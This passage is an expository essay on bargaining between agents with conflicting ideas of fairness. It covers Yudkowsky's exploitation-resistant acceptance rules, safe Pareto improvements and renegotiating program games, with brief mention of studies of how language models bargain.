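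No rule can escape the trade-off. If player 2's agent plays its part in an egalitarian equilibrium, player 1's agent can't average more than 2 against it, because otherwise player 1 would gain by deviating from that equilibrium. By the same argument, player 2 can't average more than 1 against a utilitarian equilibrium strategy. So when each side plays an equilibrium strategy for its own preferred criterion, neither gets more than it would by accepting the other's criterion. In the concert game, that means at most 2 for player 1 and 1 for player 2. A strategy that does better than this against rival criteria can't be in equilibrium, so some opponent can exploit it.

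Equilibrium strategies may also do much worse than (2, 1). If both agents permanently punish any departure from their own criterion, each soon concludes that the other has departed, and they punish each other for the rest of the game.

Language models seem to lean towards flexibility. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, language models and Bayesian agents (which calculate the most profitable trade from their beliefs) in the same bargaining game. The Bayesian agents bargained aggressively and rejected many offers, people made concessions to be fair, and the models accepted most offers. Total gains were similar, so comparing only those would miss these differences. An agent that accepts most offers will rarely clash with other players, but it lets them set the terms.

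Competition between developers might push the other way. *PieArena* (2026) looks for behaviour that helps language models win a larger share of the gains, using 3,270 deals across 156 pairings of models. The analysis covers only negotiations in which both sides gained, and the same behaviour could also cause more breakdowns.

### Accepting bad terms only some of the time

An agent can be flexible without rewarding those who insist on their own terms, if it makes sure that they gain nothing by insisting. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, proposed accepting terms you consider unfair only if the other side also does worse than it would under terms you consider fair.

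Suppose two players play a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which, each round, mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 2 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets nothing. Cooperating throughout gives (12, 12), and defecting throughout gives (8, 8). You consider (12, 12) fair, but the other player offers to cooperate in only three rounds if you cooperate in all four, which gives (9, 14). If you accept, everyone who can predict your behaviour will make you the same offer. So you should refuse, even though you would get 9 by accepting and only 8 if you both defected throughout.

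If the other player sincerely believes that (11, 13) is fair, accepting it would also reward people for having convenient beliefs. But you can safely accept (10, 11), because the other player gets 11 instead of the 12 they would get under your fair terms. The other player can accept it for the same reason, since you get 10 instead of the 11 you would get under theirs. Both players do worse than under either idea of fairness, but better than at (8, 8).

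Stuart Armstrong proposed in reply that each player should get exactly what the other thinks they deserve. Here that gives (11, 12), which is better for both than (10, 11). But the other player gets 12 whether or not they make an excessive claim, so they have no reason to avoid making one. Lowering their payoff slightly when they claim too much gives them a reason. *Cooperative Oracles* later generalized the approach by giving every player a set of outcomes in which they don't feel exploited.

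In a one-off game, players can produce the loss by refusing at random. *Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky 2016) gives a rule for splitting $10, which both players lose if the responder refuses. A responder who considers $5 fair accepts a lower offer q with probability (5/(10 − q))^1.01. Without the exponent, any low offer would earn the proposer exactly $5 on average, and the exponent lowers that slightly. The table compares the rule with acceptance rates Yudkowsky reports from an experiment with people.

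| Offer | Acceptance under the rule | Proposer's average | Acceptance by people | Proposer's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.98 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.97 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 62% | $4.96 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.95 | 20% | $1.80 |

People also refused low offers often enough to make them unprofitable, but they refused far more often than the rule requires. That could make sense if some responders are more willing to accept low offers. Suppose most responders accept offers of $3 with probability 70%, which gives the proposer $4.90 on average. If more than one responder in fourteen accepts such offers 90% of the time, proposers who can't tell the responders apart do better by offering $3 than by offering $5. The other responders then have to refuse more often to deter low offers.

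In the concert game, an egalitarian player 2 whose opponent always goes to Bach should go there just under half the time. Player 1 then averages slightly less than 2, the payoff from meeting at Stravinsky, and so gains nothing by insisting on Bach. Player 2 averages about 0.5, which is better than nothing but half of what always going to Bach would earn. This rule lowers payoffs only slightly when the players' ideas of fairness are close, as with an offer of $4, but by a lot when they are far apart, as they are here.

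Yudkowsky accepts such losses in exchange for good incentives. He cites Armstrong's proof that any bargaining solution that is always Pareto-optimal will sometimes give players a reason to lie about their payoffs. The rule assumes that each player knows what the other stands to gain and can predict the other's response before making a demand. It can't deter someone who committed to Bach after guessing wrongly that player 2 would always give in.

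### Improving the result without choosing a criterion

Players who can't agree on what is fair may still agree to make conflict between them less harmful. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine two countries that both want a stretch of desert. Each can demand it or hold back, with or without an army. Each is better off with an army whatever the other does, so both will have one. If both demand the desert, they fight a devastating war.

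Each government leaves the decision to a representative, and neither knows how the two representatives will play. The governments can still do better by instructing their representatives not to raise an army and to treat a clash of demands without armies as if it were as bad as war. The representatives then face a game with the same structure as before, so one should expect them to make the same demands, but if both demand the desert, there is no war. Each government's instructions must be binding and conditional on the other giving the same ones, because otherwise a country could profit by sending its army after all.

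This is a safe Pareto improvement, a change that leaves every player at least as well off however they would have played the original game. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives never choose an action when a different one would be better whatever the other representative does. They also assume that representatives play two games alike if they differ only in the names of the actions and in the units and zero points of the payoffs. They don't assume that the representatives share a criterion, or that anyone can predict which equilibrium they will reach.

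Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, also let players make payments. In their version of Chicken, player 2 can also concede, which gives payoffs of (8, 0). Player 2 would never do this voluntarily, because swerving always gives them a higher payoff. The players agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on slips of paper, reveal them together, and then do what they committed to do for that combination. For example, if only player 1 wrote "dare", player 2 concedes and player 1 pays player 2 an amount worth 3.

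| | Chicken | With slips of paper |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only player 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff v in the original game becomes 0.5v + 2.5, so the new game has the same structure, and no payoff is lower than before. Players can accept the new game even if each is sure of getting their own way. Each would then expect 5 from the original game, and no fixed agreement could give both of them that much, because their payoffs never total more than 8. With the slips, both still expect 5 and lose much less if they are wrong.

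The method doesn't work in the concert example without payments. It must leave (4, 1) and (2, 2) unchanged, because both are Pareto-optimal and it must not make either worse for anyone. Player 1's payoffs can change only from v to mv + b, and the only such change that keeps 4 and 2 the same also keeps 0 the same, so a mismatch must still give a payoff of 0.

If the players can pay each other in units that both value equally, an improvement exists, but it can raise only player 1's payoffs. The largest improvement turns (2, 2) into (3, 2), by having the players meet at Bach and player 1 pay 1 to player 2, and turns a mismatch into (2, 0). The new game is also a problem for the assumption that players treat games of the same structure alike. Bach and Stravinsky now have the same total, 5, so a utilitarian who used to insist on Bach has no reason to prefer it. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky criteria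 ignore changes of unit and would choose as before. With smaller improvements, Bach still has the higher total.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also let players sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on what the slips say. Improvements then exist in almost every game where the total payoff can vary. In randomly generated games, their methods found improvements much more often than earlier methods, and payments helped most.

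### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, dropped the requirement that the new game keep the old structure. Each player submits a computer program that can read the other's code before acting. The programs work out what would happen by default and look for something better if the result is wasteful. They could fail again if each insisted on a different improvement, so each program offers a list. At the concerts, this would work as follows:

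- The default programs go to different concerts, for a result of (0, 0).
- Player 1's program lists every outcome that gives player 2 exactly 1 and player 1 at least 2.
- Player 2's program lists every outcome that gives player 1 exactly 2 and player 2 at least 1.
- The only outcome on both lists is (2, 1), so the programs carry it out. If the lists had nothing in common, they would keep the default.

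The programs can produce (2, 1) with a shared signal that sends the players to Bach, to Stravinsky, or to different concerts, each a third of the time. Each player gets what they would have got by giving in. Neither player takes a risk by offering these terms, because an opponent who holds out gets no more than they would by conceding. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about what players believe, each is always willing to use a program that guarantees at least this much. They also showed that the guarantee can't be any higher in general.

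If the players' lists share several outcomes, they still have to agree on how to choose among them. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that this is a pure coordination problem, because a player who adopts the other's rule can adjust their own list to get the same result.

However, a guaranteed floor may encourage players to insist on their preferred concert. If every mismatch pays (2, 1), player 1 never does worse by going to Bach, nor player 2 by going to Stravinsky. Players who would otherwise have followed a fair coin, with expected payoffs of (3, 1.5), might then both insist and get (2, 1). That is still better than the (1.33, 0.67) they would expect from the mixed equilibrium. Whether the floor helps therefore depends on what the players would have done without it.

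DiGiovanni (2026) discusses this danger in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. (CLR is the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in London.) One proposed safeguard is to take part only if the other side demands no more from participants than from those who refuse. Checking this requires knowing how the other program would have behaved in a situation that didn't arise, which is possible if its code is readable but hard otherwise.

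The proof also assumes that the players submit their programs at the same time and that nobody punishes an opponent merely for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni thinks both assumptions are open to question and says the algorithm needs reworking because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

Timing may be the larger obstacle in practice. DiGiovanni describes two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If verifying the other's commitment takes time, both may commit before either learns what the other has done. DiGiovanni expects advanced systems to use safe improvements by default, but warns that a hasty early commitment, by an AI system or its developers, could rule them out.
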